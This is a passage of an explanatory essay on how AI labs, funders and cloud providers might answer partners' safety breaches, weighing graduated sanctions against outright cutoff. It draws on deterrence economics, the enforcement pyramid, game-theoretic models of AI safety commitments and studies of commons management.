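# Graduated and all-or-nothing responses to partners' safety violations in AI deployment

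## Partners, violations and the possible responses

Organisations that fund, build or host artificial intelligence (AI) do much of their work through others. A foundation pays research groups, an AI lab sells access to its model to companies that build products on it, and a cloud provider rents out the computers on which the model runs. These arrangements usually carry safety terms, and occasionally one side discovers that the other has seriously breached them. The side that must decide how to respond is the *enforcer*, which may be a funder, a lab, a cloud provider or a platform. The *partner* is the organisation that holds the enforcer's grant or contract. A *serious safety violation* is a breach of agreed safety or security terms that causes grave harm or creates a substantial risk of it. The enforcer can use a *graduated response*, a set of increasingly severe measures matched to the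 gravity of the violation and the partner's record. Or it can use an *all-or-nothing response*, in which full cutoff is the only real sanction, so it either ends the relationship or does nothing.

In an invented example, a company called Tarnbrook sells an assistant that answers chemistry questions for factories, farms and hospital pharmacies. The assistant runs on an AI lab's language model, and Tarnbrook pays the lab for each question. Because the model can provide a good deal of information about poisons, the contract requires Tarnbrook to run every answer through a filter, on Tarnbrook's own servers, that blocks instructions for making toxic agents. A customer sends the lab a screenshot of an answer that the filter should have blocked. After a few phone calls, the lab learns that Tarnbrook's engineers switched the filter off eleven weeks ago because it slowed the product down and kept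 blocking ordinary questions about pesticides. About 3,000 customers use the assistant. Nobody yet knows whether any of them has used it to make anything dangerous, or whether Tarnbrook's management knew the filter was off.

### What the lab could do

The mildest response is a private *warning*. The lab tells Tarnbrook that it has found a violation and expects a remedy, but leaves all access in place. The contract may attach a *cure period*, which is the time a party in breach has to fix the breach before the other party may terminate the contract.

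Since the filter is still off while the two sides exchange letters, the lab might also take an *interim measure*, a step that prevents harm while the enforcer establishes the facts, without implying a finding of fault. For instance, it could start screening Tarnbrook's traffic with its own filter that same afternoon.

A *restriction* removes or limits part of the partner's access or funding while the rest continues. The lab could cap the number of questions per hour, or refuse questions about toxic compounds from everyone except the hospital pharmacies. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists such tools for AI developers: limits on particular users, on the frequency of access, on the model's capabilities and on permitted uses, and, as the most severe measure, shutting down the model. The paper is mainly concerned with dangerous models, not misbehaving partners. The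 difference is large for the most severe measures, because pulling a model from the market affects all the lab's customers, while cutting off Tarnbrook affects only Tarnbrook and whoever relies on it.

*Suspension* temporarily stops all access or funding while the contract or grant remains in force. *Termination* permanently ends the contract or grant. After either, the enforcer may grant *reinstatement*, the return of access or funding, usually on conditions. For example, the lab might ask for an outside engineer to confirm that the filter is running again. The enforcer may also impose *debarment*, which excludes the partner from future grants or contracts for a set period. Without debarment, Tarnbrook could apply for a new contract the day after losing its old one.

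Several of these responses can involve the same technical act, in which the lab disables the key that Tarnbrook's software uses to reach the model. Disabling it for two days while the lab investigates is an interim measure, disabling it until Tarnbrook restores the filter is a suspension, and disabling it permanently is a termination. Tarnbrook and its customers cannot tell from the error message which of these has happened, so the lab has to tell them.

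### Three relations

A funder gives its grantee money, usually in instalments, and often some standing too, because other funders treat a grant as a recommendation. It sees little of the daily work and relies on the grantee's own progress reports, on accounts, and on occasional visits or audits. It can withhold unpaid instalments, attach new conditions to them, or decline to renew the grant. It will struggle to recover money already spent on salaries, and it cannot shut off a dataset or trained model that the money produced, because the grantee keeps it when the funding stops.

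A lab runs the model on its own servers, and the deployer's software sends it text and receives replies through an application programming interface (API). Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) explains that this arrangement lets the lab monitor how customers use the model, block those who break the rules, change the rules, and retract a capability that proves harmful. The lab loses most of this control once it hands the model over as a file, because it cannot take back information it has shared and the recipient can pass the file on. For the same reason, O'Brien and colleagues leave openly released models out of their scheme, and they advise labs to be careful about deals that give a partner the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

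Even with an API, the lab can see only what happens on its own servers. Its records would show that the model wrote a dangerous answer for Tarnbrook, a case the contract provided for, but not whether the filter then caught it, because the filter runs on Tarnbrook's servers.

Outsiders also discovered the problem in a real case from November 2025. FoloToy, a toymaker in Singapore, sold a talking teddy bear called Kumma whose default model was OpenAI's GPT-4o. Researchers at the Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), an American consumer organisation, got the bear to discuss sexual topics in graphic detail. According to CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025), PIRG then announced that OpenAI had told it the developer was suspended for violating OpenAI's policies. FoloToy took its AI toys off sale, carried out what it described as a full week of review and testing, and resumed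 sales the same month. Landymore, in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, found that customers could again choose OpenAI models in the toy's web portal, now the newer GPT-5.1. Neither company answered when he asked whether OpenAI had formally reinstated FoloToy. But the news agency AFP, citing FoloToy's website, reported that the bear ran on a chatbot from Coze, a platform of the Chinese firm ByteDance. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. If the website was right at the time, FoloToy had found another supplier, and withdrawing a model is less effective against a deployer that can do that.

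Some of a lab's partners are suppliers, such as a vendor that tests a new model for dangerous abilities before release. The lab pays the vendor and gives it confidential early access to the model. The lab sees the vendor's reports and whatever the vendor does inside the lab's own systems. It can stop paying and end the access, but it cannot take back what the vendor's staff have already learned.

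Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, examined what cloud providers, which supply customers with computing power, could enforce. A provider knows who pays and has basic technical data on how the customer uses the hardware. This is probably enough to distinguish training a large model from running one day to day, and to estimate how much computation the customer has used. But without direct access to the customer's code and data, the provider cannot check what data went into a model or whether the customer ran a particular safety evaluation.

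Cloud providers lean towards all-or-nothing responses partly because they have trouble targeting anything smaller than an account. They can close an account easily, and routinely do. Heim and colleagues judged that, in 2024, a provider could not yet cut off one particular model and leave the customer's other work running unless it looked at code or data. They do mention milder steps, such as slowing a customer down pending an investigation, switching off the suspect workload, or levying a fine. But to switch off the right workload, the provider must first know which one it is, and often somebody else would have to tell it.

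In all these relationships, the enforcer may need the partner as much as the partner needs it. Heim and colleagues note that many prominent AI companies are either large cloud providers themselves or strategic partners of one, as OpenAI is of Microsoft and Anthropic is of Amazon and Google. Closing an account of that size would damage the provider's own business. A funder may know of only one group able to do the work it wants, and a lab may have only one vendor with the clearance to test for biological risks. If Tarnbrook brings in a tenth of the lab's revenue, the head of sales will take part in discussions about the filter.

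### What a response is for

People in that meeting could agree that the lab must "do something" and still want quite different things.

Some responses are meant to stop the present harm. To use one, the lab needs to know little more than that the filter is off. Blame is irrelevant, but speed matters a great deal. The response succeeds once dangerous answers no longer reach anybody. The lab might achieve this completely with its own filter, with almost no disruption to the hospitals.

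Others aim to change future conduct, both Tarnbrook's and that of every other deployer who hears about the case. For this purpose blame matters, because punishing an honest mistake teaches a different lesson from punishing a deliberate shortcut. The lab therefore has to find out who decided what. The measure also has to penalize Tarnbrook, or at least threaten to. If the lab restores access as soon as the filter is back on, the hazard ends, but Tarnbrook has had a faster product for eleven weeks and has no incentive to prevent a repeat.

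Still others no longer believe Tarnbrook. Suppose its monthly compliance statements said throughout the eleven weeks that the filter was running. The lab relies on such statements because it cannot inspect Tarnbrook's servers every day, so a partner that lies in them has removed the basis of the arrangement, even if the lapse turns out to have been harmless. These people decide about termination by judging whether the lab can go on working with Tarnbrook at all, and they treat the amount of harm as secondary evidence. Conversely, a partner that has a grave accident but reports it within the hour may keep the lab's trust.

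Confusing these purposes does practical damage. In late 2026 a developer lost access to his whole Google account, which raised fears that people who misused Google's AI services could lose their email and photographs. In a statement on 30 November, reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Can Gemini Or Antigravity Policy Violation Affect Your Entire Google Account?*, Google said that automated systems that look for hijacked accounts had locked the account by mistake, and that the lock had nothing to do with AI use. Google added that it would normally warn a user who violated its AI rules and then disable only the service concerned, though NDTV Profit points out that its written policy allows repeated violations to affect the account itself. From outside, a protective step had looked like a much harsher punishment than Google said it would normally impose.

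A single measure can serve more than one purpose. OpenAI's suspension of FoloToy cut off the toy's access to the models it covered and presumably caught other toymakers' attention. The apparent return of access does not show whether a week's review was enough to change how FoloToy works.

### The dispute over steps and cutoff

Supporters of graduated responses appeal to *proportionality*, the requirement that a measure suit its purpose, go no further than needed and sacrifice no more than it protects. Ending a service that 3,000 customers rely on seems disproportionate when the violation is a filter that an engineer could restore in an afternoon. Supporters also doubt that the threat of termination is credible. A *credible threat* is a sanction that the enforcer would find worth carrying out once the violation has happened. Tarnbrook's managers can see that termination would cost the lab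 a tenth of its revenue, so they may not believe the lab would go through with it.

This side also puts great weight on keeping influence over the partner. While the contract runs, the lab can demand records, send an inspector and offer full access as a reward. After termination it can do none of this, and Tarnbrook may be selling the same unfiltered assistant on a rival's model. Another argument is *marginal deterrence*, the incentive to choose a lesser violation over a graver one because the graver one brings a heavier punishment. If every serious breach ends the relationship, a partner that has already committed one has little more to lose by hiding it or committing a worse one.

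Supporters of cutoff reply that a clear rule matters more than a finely adjusted one. Any engineer at Tarnbrook can understand that switching off the filter means losing the model. A scale of penalties invites argument over which one applies, and the partner with the largest account is well placed to win it. Supporters also say cutoff is faster, since a thirty-day cure period allows thirty more days without a filter unless the lab also takes an interim measure. They worry most that partners will treat a small penalty as a price. If the filter costs Tarnbrook $50,000 a month in lost business and the penalty for switching it off is $20,000, a manager may pay the penalty and consider the matter settled, and a warning would cost Tarnbrook even less.

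The two positions overlap. Supporters of graduated responses can skip the lower steps when a violation is bad enough, and supporters of cutoff can accept a short pause to check the facts. Published terms often leave the choice open. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for example, allows the company to warn, throttle, limit, suspend or terminate, in no prescribed order. The two camps disagree about what an enforcer should do by default when the violation is serious, the partner's apology is plausible and only some of the facts are known.

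One argument against relying on termination alone is that it leads enforcers to overreact to some violations and ignore others. Suppose an enforcer's only tool is termination, and it cuts off a partner when the harm the violation would go on to cause if nobody responded is greater than the harm the cutoff would do to the enforcer and everyone downstream. If cutting off a large partner would do 100 units of harm, the enforcer ignores a violation that would cause 40. If cutting off a small partner would do 5, the enforcer ends the contract over a violation that would cause 6, which is less than a sixth of the harm it ignored from the large partner.

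If the enforcer can also impose a restriction that removes four fifths of the large partner's harm and costs 15, it prevents 32 units of harm where it would otherwise have done nothing, a net gain of 17. If *h* were 110, termination would yield a net gain of 10 and the restriction a net gain of 73. These figures are invented and leave out deterrence. They also assume that the restriction works, and a cloud provider that can't single out a model may not have one that does.

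In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues expected something similar with the shutdown of whole models. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many other products depended on them. O'Brien and colleagues feared that companies would grow less willing to act once their customers' applications relied heavily on a model, because shutdown could break those applications, send customers to competitors and, in some industries, cause deaths. They proposed targeted restrictions partly to make it easier for companies to act as a precaution. Their forecast was argued from incentives, but the same incentives apply to an enforcer whose only possible response to a large partner's violation is termination. These incentives also give the enforcer a reason not to look hard for violations, since confirming one would force it to choose between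 a cutoff that would badly hurt it and a visible failure to act.

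## How the size, certainty and credibility of a sanction affect behaviour

Tarnbrook's engineers gained something by switching off the filter, and they ran some risk of losing the lab's model. Economists usually analyse that kind of choice with a theory built for crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumed that people commit an offence when they expect more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. Applied to a partner and a safety term, this means a violation does not pay when

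*p* × *q* × *L* > *G*

Here *p* is the chance that the enforcer detects the violation, *q* is the chance that it then acts, *L* is the partner's loss from the sanction, and *G* is the partner's gain from the violation. Becker used a single probability of conviction. Splitting it in two suits private enforcers, who quite often know of a violation and do nothing.

If *p* is 0.5, *q* is 0.8 and *L* is 10, the partner expects to lose 4, so it gains from a violation worth 5 to it but not from one worth 3. Because the terms multiply, even a very large *L* has little deterrent effect when *p* or *q* is close to zero.

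The condition assumes the partner cares only about the average outcome. Becker also considered people who like or dislike risk. Raising the probability of punishment deters people who like risk more than raising its severity by the same percentage, and the reverse is true for people who dislike risk. He quotes a judge who thought certainty of detection "far more important than severity of punishment", which, if true, implies that offenders on balance like risk. Some partners have good reason to like risk. A start-up that will fail without a fast launch cannot lose more than the company itself, so a sanction of ten times the company's value deters it no more than one that just closes it.

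Detecting violations costs money, while writing a harsher penalty into a rulebook costs almost nothing. Becker therefore found that, if offenders are indifferent to risk, society loses least by catching very few of them and punishing those few extremely hard. A lab that applied this result would audit almost nobody and put immediate termination in every contract. This works only if a harsher penalty doesn't change the chance that a violation is detected or the chance that the enforcer acts on it, and private enforcers can't safely assume either.

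### Threats too costly to carry out

Suppose a violation is worth 2 units to the partner and will do 3 units of harm to the enforcer if it continues. The enforcer can stop the harm either by terminating the contract or by imposing a restriction. These figures are invented.

| | Restriction | Termination |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the partner (*L*) | 6 | 20 |
| Cost to the enforcer | 0.5 | 8 |
| Worth carrying out, to stop a harm of 3? | Yes | No |
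| Partner's expected loss at *p* = 0.5 | 3 | 0, or 10 if binding |
| Partner's expected loss at *p* = 0.15 | 0.9 | 0, or 3 if binding |

The enforcer would lose 8 by terminating and save only 3. A partner that can work this out sets *q* at zero and ignores the threat, even though termination would hurt it badly. The partner believes the threat of restriction because the enforcer would lose only 0.5 by imposing it. If the enforcer detects half of all violations, restriction deters the partner, because its expected loss of 3 exceeds its gain of 2. If the enforcer detects 15 per cent, the expected loss falls to 0.9 and restriction no longer deters. Termination would still deter at that rate, but only if the enforcer were bound to carry it out.

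The restriction works whenever *p* is above one third, and binding termination works whenever *p* is above one tenth. When *p* is 0.15, an enforcer can therefore try to find a way to bind itself to termination or put the same effort into detection. If the lab's staff posed as ordinary customers and sent Tarnbrook's assistant a few forbidden questions each week, they might raise *p* to 0.4, and the lab would no longer need to threaten termination.

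In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) describe the same difficulty among government regulators. Some agencies' only effective power is to withdraw a licence. They can use it only against the most extraordinary offences, because few people will accept a regulator taking a television station off the air for an ordinary one. Similarly, juries who think death is too harsh a sentence for rape will not convict rapists, and many police officers decline to arrest drunk drivers who would face mandatory imprisonment. In each case, a larger *L* has lowered *q*.

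A larger *L* can also reduce *p*. Ayres and Braithwaite draw on fieldwork in coal mines and nursing homes, where safety directors sometimes took an inspector aside, pointed out a hazard that head office had refused to pay to fix, and asked the inspector to insist on a repair. Inspectors who came as friendly persuaders heard much more of this than those who came as tough enforcers. If fear of termination silenced enough of Tarnbrook's engineers to cut *p* from 0.15 to 0.09, the expected loss from a binding termination would fall from 3 to 1.8, which is again less than the gain from the violation. But Ayres and Braithwaite also think that people inform partly because they fear punishment themselves, so an enforcer that never punishes would also hear little.

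A threat can sometimes deter a partner who doubts that the enforcer would carry it out. At *p* = 0.5, the threat of termination works if the partner thinks there is more than a one-in-five chance that the enforcer would follow through, and few partners know exactly what the enforcer would lose by doing so. Ayres and Braithwaite describe a study of British water pollution inspectors, who played up the humiliation of a court appearance because the actual fines were tiny. They wonder how long such a bluff would last in a country where firms litigate more readily.

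### Binding oneself in advance

The standard answer to the credibility problem is *precommitment*, in which the enforcer binds itself before any violation to carry out the sanction, even if it would later prefer not to. Ayres and Braithwaite compare mandatory punishment to an army that burns the bridges behind it. A lab could make termination automatic in the contract, give the decision to an outside panel, or announce its policy so publicly that backing down would embarrass it. In the example, precommitment raises the partner's expected loss at *p* = 0.15 from 0 to 3. If the threat deters every partner and the enforcer never makes a mistake, the enforcer never incurs the loss of 8.

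A termination clause alone may not make the threat credible. Once a violation has happened, the partner would lose 20 from termination and the enforcer a net 5, so both would gain by waiving the clause, and the partner could even pay the enforcer to waive it. The commitment holds only if a third party can refuse the waiver, or if the enforcer has other partners to consider. If one waiver leads two more partners to commit the same violation, the enforcer loses 6 to save 5. A lab with hundreds of deployers can therefore make the threat more convincingly than a foundation with a single grantee in the field.

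Precommitment has a serious drawback when detection errs. Let *e* be the chance that the enforcer wrongly finds a compliant partner in violation. A compliant partner then also risks the sanction, so deterrence depends on the difference between *p* and *e*, and the condition becomes (*p* − *e*) × *q* × *L* > *G*. Stigler (1974) makes this point about criminal courts in his 1970 paper *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, arguing that convicting innocent people encourages crime because it narrows the gap between what the guilty and the innocent can expect. With binding termination and *p* at 0.15, violating adds 2.2 to the partner's expected loss if *e* is 0.04, which barely deters, and 1.8 if *e* is 0.06, which does not. The restriction at *p* = 0.5 still deters when *e* is 0.06.

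Suppose 100 partners face the binding rule with *e* at 0.04, and all of them are deterred. Four lose their contracts by mistake, even though they complied. Those four lose a total of 80, and the enforcer loses 32. The enforcer may still think the rule is worthwhile, because it could have lost 300 from 100 violations at 3 each. But to get that result, it gave up the discretion that would have let it spare the four.

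### A heavier sanction for a graver violation

The discussion so far has assumed that the partner has only one way to break the rules. Stigler pointed out that offenders also choose how serious an offence to commit. If a thief loses a hand for stealing five dollars, he may as well steal five thousand.

Suppose Tarnbrook gains 2 by switching the filter off for pesticide questions only, and 5 by switching it off altogether. If either violation leads to binding termination and *p* is 0.15, the expected loss is 3 in both cases. The smaller violation would leave Tarnbrook 1 worse off and the larger one would leave it 2 better off, so a rule severe enough to deter the smaller violation pushes Tarnbrook into the larger one.

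A graduated scale does not automatically fix this. If the lab answers the smaller violation with the restriction and the larger one with binding termination, and *p* is still 0.15, Tarnbrook's expected loss is 0.9 for the smaller violation and 3 for the larger. That leaves it a net gain of 1.1 or 2. It still prefers the larger violation, which adds 3 to its gain and only 2.1 to its expected loss. At *p* = 0.5, the expected losses under the same scale rise to 3 and 10, and Tarnbrook would expect a net loss from either violation.

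An enforcer that relies on termination alone can keep some marginal deterrence, provided it investigates grave violations much harder than slight ones. Stigler expected the state to pursue larger crimes more tenaciously, so that the chance of being caught rises with the size of the crime, as the punishment does. If the lab had a 30 per cent chance of noticing a filter that was off altogether, binding termination would mean an expected loss of 6 and would deter even that violation.

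Later theorists disagree with the simple rule that penalties should rise in step with harm. Mookherjee and Png (1994), in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, found that for less harmful acts the expected penalty should rise by less than the harm does, and that some very minor acts should carry no penalty at all. Rasmusen (1995) showed that when false convictions are costly, the best penalty sometimes jumps at a certain level of harm. Garvie and Keeler (1994) list risk aversion among the reasons the largest possible fine may not be the best. The theory supports heavier sanctions for graver violations, but a contract with two or three widely spaced steps fits it as well as a finely graded scale.

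### Treating partners by their record

A sanction can also depend on what the partner did last time. Winston Harrington proposed a model of this kind in 1988 to explain a puzzle about American pollution control. According to the paper *Regulatory dealing*, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rarely pursued the violations it saw, and the expected penalty was small compared with the cost of compliance, yet firms complied much of the time. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) describes the model as placing firms in one of two groups, with different chances of inspection and different fines, and moving them between the groups according to their record.

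An example shows why this helps. The restriction lowers a partner's payoff by 6, and the enforcer has enough staff to inspect each partner in one period out of five. Inspections are always accurate. A violator gains 2 a period and expects to lose 1.2, so nobody complies. The enforcer then divides its partners into an ordinary list, where the chance of inspection is 0.15 a period, and a watch list, where it is 0.3. A partner caught violating goes on the watch list and returns to the ordinary list when an inspection finds it complying.

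On the ordinary list, a partner still gains 1.1 a period by violating. On the watch list it gains only 0.2 by violating, but if it complies there, it returns to the ordinary list after an average of 3.3 periods. It can then violate for an average of 6.7 periods before being caught. Over that ten-period cycle it gains about 0.73 a period, more than the 0.2 from violating on the watch list, so a patient partner complies whenever it is on the watch list. The enforcer carries out the same number of inspections as before and gets compliance a third of the time instead of never.

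That may be a real improvement for factory discharges, but it achieves little for a filter that blocks poison recipes, because the partner violates whenever it is in good standing. The scheme works better if being on the watch list is itself unpleasant. Once the audits and delays on the list reduce the partner's payoff by more than 2.2 a period, the partner does best to comply from the start.

It is uncertain how far Harrington's result extends. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, observed that it depends heavily on the assumptions that firms are identical and that the regulator knows their compliance costs, and showed that it may not hold without them. Participants in Cason and Gangadharan's laboratory experiment also changed their behaviour less sharply than the model predicts. *Regulatory dealing* gives another explanation for the same puzzle, that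 the agency tolerates violations in one place to obtain more compliance in another. A lab makes this kind of deal when it overlooks a deployer's late paperwork in return for prompt incident reports.

### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite arranged sanctions of rising severity into an *enforcement pyramid*. In their example, the regulator begins with persuasion. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then moves to civil fines, criminal prosecution, temporary suspension of the licence and, at the peak, permanent revocation. Each layer's width shows how often the regulator uses that measure, so most cases end at the bottom. The regulator moves up the pyramid while the firm resists and back down when it complies.

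Ayres and Braithwaite claim that mild steps work because severe ones can follow. A warning letter by itself does a firm almost no harm. But in the worked example, a partner that receives a warning and knows that a restriction with a loss of 6 will follow if it doesn't comply has good reason to give up a gain of 2. Ayres and Braithwaite also argue that the more severe the peak, the more often the regulator will succeed by persuasion.

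If termination is not credible when the enforcer discovers the violation, it is hard to see why putting it at the top of a pyramid should make it credible. One answer is that the enforcer's calculation changes on the way up. At first it compares a loss of 8 from termination with a harm of 3 from the violation. Suppose the partner then ignores a warning and works around a restriction, and the enforcer comes to expect three more violations of the same size. Termination would now prevent a harm of 9, which is more than the loss of 8. The enforcer may also have used the time to find another vendor, which reduces that loss. Where none of this happens, because the partner is irreplaceable and each violation is fairly small, the threat of termination is still not credible, and the lower sanctions deter only through the penalties they impose themselves.

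Severe sanctions also become more credible when the partner helps to carry them out. Ayres and Braithwaite borrow an idea from economic work on cartels, in which a short, painful period is followed by a longer one of restored relations, which the offender reaches sooner by cooperating. The American securities regulator did something similar when it persuaded firms such as Gulf Oil to pay independent lawyers to report publicly on the firms' misconduct. A lab could offer Tarnbrook a two-week suspension if it paid for an outside audit, and a much longer suspension if it refused.

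The early evidence that a severe final sanction keeps firms in line was thin. In a study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies, one cluster had enormous powers, such as taking over banks or stopping production on oil rigs, and hardly ever used them. This could mean either that the powers kept firms in line or that the agencies were afraid to use them. Braithwaite, in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, acknowledged that the data could not measure how effective the agencies were. Later field studies and experiments, covered in the next section, test the idea better. A later article, *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory*, restricts the claim on other grounds. It reports that nonviolent resistance to regimes succeeds twice as often as armed struggle, and that a violent wing makes nonviolent resistance less effective. Armed struggle is very different from a software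 contract, but the finding counts against a general law that a more severe final sanction always helps.

### What a mild first step reveals

Partners break safety terms for different reasons, and the enforcer usually cannot tell at the start which reason applies. Ayres and Braithwaite cite Chester Bowles, a wartime American price official, who concluded that 20 per cent of firms would obey any rule unconditionally, 5 per cent would try to evade it, and the remaining 75 per cent would probably obey if the threat to the 5 per cent were credible. These figures are one administrator's impression, but they illustrate the regulator's problem. A regulator that relies on persuasion alone invites abuse by firms that care only about money, while one that punishes at the outset insults firms that were trying to behave well and may lose their goodwill.

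A warning helps an enforcer tell honest mistakes from deliberate violations. Suppose 100 partners break a rule, 80 by mistake and 20 deliberately. After a warning, 90 per cent of the first group and 30 per cent of the second fix the problem within a week. So 78 partners fix it, including 6 deliberate violators, and 22 do not, including 14 deliberate violators. The enforcer can then revise its estimate of the chance that a partner acted deliberately from 20 per cent to about 8 per cent for those that fixed the problem and 64 per cent for those that did not. It would not have learned this if it had terminated all 100 contracts on the first day.

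A deliberate violator that understands the test will fix the problem promptly and wait for the enforcer to look elsewhere. Stigler described choosing a penalty as a problem of statistical inference, in which the authorities estimate a person's lasting tendency to offend from a sample of behaviour, and the estimate improves as the sample grows. One prompt repair is a very small sample, so the enforcer learns more from how the partner behaves over the next few months, when the partner no longer expects anyone to check. Even then, the behaviour may reflect an individual more than the company. Regulators told Braithwaite that the same firm could be reasonable or impossible depending on which manager was on duty.

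### False alarms and the last period

Ayres and Braithwaite base part of their case on a model by John Scholz, in which a regulator and a firm meet repeatedly and each can cooperate or cheat. A good strategy for the regulator is *tit-for-tat*, which means cooperating until the firm cheats, then punishing it, and forgiving it once it complies again. This works well when each side can see what the other did. If monitoring is noisy, the regulator will sometimes punish a firm that was complying, the firm will respond by obstructing the regulator, and the two can go on punishing each other.

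An enforcer can cut off fewer compliant partners by waiting for a second alarm before imposing the heaviest sanction. If a compliant partner triggers a false alarm in 4 per cent of periods, terminating at the first alarm cuts off about a third of compliant partners within ten periods, while waiting for the second cuts off about 6 per cent. But waiting also gives guilty partners a second chance. If monitoring has a 0.15 probability of detecting each constant violator in a period, the first-alarm rule catches 80 per cent of violators within ten periods and the second-alarm rule 46 per cent. If the probability is 0.5, either rule catches about 99 per cent or more. Waiting therefore lets many more violators escape only when monitoring is poor. It also protects the innocent less if errors repeat, as they would if the lab's software flagged the same harmless pesticide questions every month.

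Repeated dealings deter violations because the partner has future business to lose, but less of that business remains as the contract runs out. If the model is worth 2 a period to Tarnbrook, it would lose 20 from termination with ten periods left and 6 with three left. At *p* = 0.15, even a binding threat means an expected loss of only 0.9 with three periods left, and almost nothing in the final period. A grantee that has received its last instalment likewise has little left to lose. Enforcers can restore some of the deterrence by holding back a payment until after the work ends, making renewal depend on the partner's record, or using debarment.

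### Too slow, or stuck at the bottom

The pyramid depends on having time to escalate. If a violation could kill people this week, a warning letter with a deadline next month comes too late. A partner that needs to violate only once, to rush a single launch or finish a single training run, can also ignore a pyramid whose lowest sanction does it no harm. Ayres and Braithwaite concede that persuasion fails against a firm that cares only about profit when regulator and firm will meet only once, although they think the state has the resources for automatic punishment only for the most serious offences.

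One reply is to start near the top of the pyramid and move down. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (3)* (2020) describes regulators enforcing new energy efficiency requirements who used an "inversed" pyramid and became more flexible once they knew firms' behaviour and plans. Another reply is that an enforcer can take an interim measure first and escalate afterwards. Both replies keep the range of measures but drop the fixed order. A later section covers how to calculate when the danger justifies going straight to cutoff.

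The opposite worry is that enforcers never move past the lower steps, because issuing another warning is always easier in the short term than escalating. Partners can exploit this. Ayres and Braithwaite cite work by Langbein and Kerwin showing that firms often gain by delaying compliance while they negotiate, even when complying would cost them less than the penalties. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that a regulator with a pyramid can raise penalties and inspect more often the longer a firm delays, but this works only if the regulator is willing to do so. They also recognise that close cooperation can end in capture, where the regulator comes to serve the industry, and propose giving citizen groups a formal role in monitoring both sides. According to John Braithwaite's website, the theory later turned to "networked escalation" against powerful corporations, in which a regulator too weak to act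 alone enlists others.

Discretion may explain both the pyramid's appeal and this weakness. The article *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?* suggests that practitioners liked the pyramid because it gave a theoretical justification for their professional autonomy, but that autonomy also lets officials choose not to escalate. A private enforcer could commit in advance to moving a case up one step on a fixed date unless a named person records a reason not to. Mistakes would do far less harm under this commitment than under a commitment to terminate. In the worked example, a mistaken restriction causes the two sides a combined loss of 6.5, compared with 28 for a mistaken termination.

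### Two formal models of AI safety commitments

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, modelled sanctions that apply only to developers who have promised to work safely. Two teams race for a large prize. In each round, a team can work safely, which has a cost, or unsafely, which is faster and has none. A team that wins by working unsafely runs some risk of a disaster that wipes out its benefits. If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, the teams are better off overall working unsafely when that risk is below one third. When it is above about 0.78, safe work becomes the norm without enforcement. Between those two levels, the teams would be better off overall working safely, but each is tempted to work unsafely.

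In a model by Han and colleagues, teams may agree before the race to work safely. If a team breaks the agreement, its rival can punish it, which slows both teams. A team that never agreed faces no sanction. Strategies spread through a population of 100 as players copied whoever was doing better. Compared with punishing all unsafe work, voluntary agreements preserved risk-taking where the risk was low, and they reduced unsafe work at intermediate risk, especially when punishment was inefficient. The credibility problem also appeared in this model, because some teams that promised safety and broke their word survived when punishment slowed the punisher as much as the cheat.

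The sanction in this model is a single fixed loss of speed, and players see violations without error. If a disaster happens, the unsafe team loses its own benefits and nobody else loses anything. The conclusion that unsafe work is sometimes better for everyone depends on this last assumption, so it would not apply to a violation that endangers the public.

In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) studied a lab that builds a general model and a deployer that adapts it. Each can pay to make the product safer, and they share the revenue, which rises with safety. A regulator may set a minimum level of safety for either or both. The researchers found that a weak minimum for the deployer alone can make the product less safe.

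Invented figures in the simplest version of Laufer and colleagues' game show how minimum safety requirements can backfire or help. Each unit of safety in the finished product earns the lab 1 and the deployer 1, and adding *x* units costs whoever adds them *x*². Without rules, each adds 0.5, the product reaches 1.0, and each side makes 0.75. If the deployer must deliver a product with at least 0.9, the lab can stop spending on safety and leave the deployer to reach 0.9 alone, even though the product already exceeded that minimum. The lab's profit rises to 0.9, the deployer's falls to 0.09, and the product is less safe than before. With minimums of 0.6 for the lab and 1.2 for the finished product, each side adds 0.6 and makes 0.84. Both sides earn more than they did without rules, and the product is safer, because each can count on the other's contribution. Laufer and colleagues call this a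 commitment device.

Nobody in their model breaks a rule, so it can't be used to compare warnings with termination. But it is relevant to how an enforcer writes its terms. If a lab requires Tarnbrook to run a filter and relaxes its own safeguards because of it, the assistant may end up more dangerous than if the lab had required nothing.

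## What experiments and field studies found about graduated sanctions

In theory, a mild sanction can deter a partner that expects the enforcer to notice a violation and respond more harshly to the next one. Researchers have studied sanctions on farmers, parents, people on probation and clothing factories. Few of these studies compared graduated with all-or-nothing responses, the choice an AI lab faces, so their relevance depends largely on what each one compared.

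### Shared pastures, forests and fisheries

Much of the enthusiasm for graduated sanctions goes back to the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described communities that had managed a shared forest, fishery or irrigation system for a very long time without a government or private owner taking it over. Many scholars had assumed that without such a takeover, users would take too much and ruin the resource. Ostrom drew eight design principles from these communities. The fifth is that users who break a rule are likely to receive a sanction that depends on the seriousness and context of the offence, from other users or from officials who answer to them.

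Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, extracted 77 separate cases from 91 later studies. In 36 of these cases, they could tell both whether the community used graduated sanctions and whether it looked after its resource.

| | Successful management | Failed management |
|---|---|---|
| Graduated sanctions present | 13 | 7 |
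| Graduated sanctions absent | 4 | 12 |

Communities with graduated sanctions succeeded 65 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. If graduated sanctions and success were unrelated, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in fifty.

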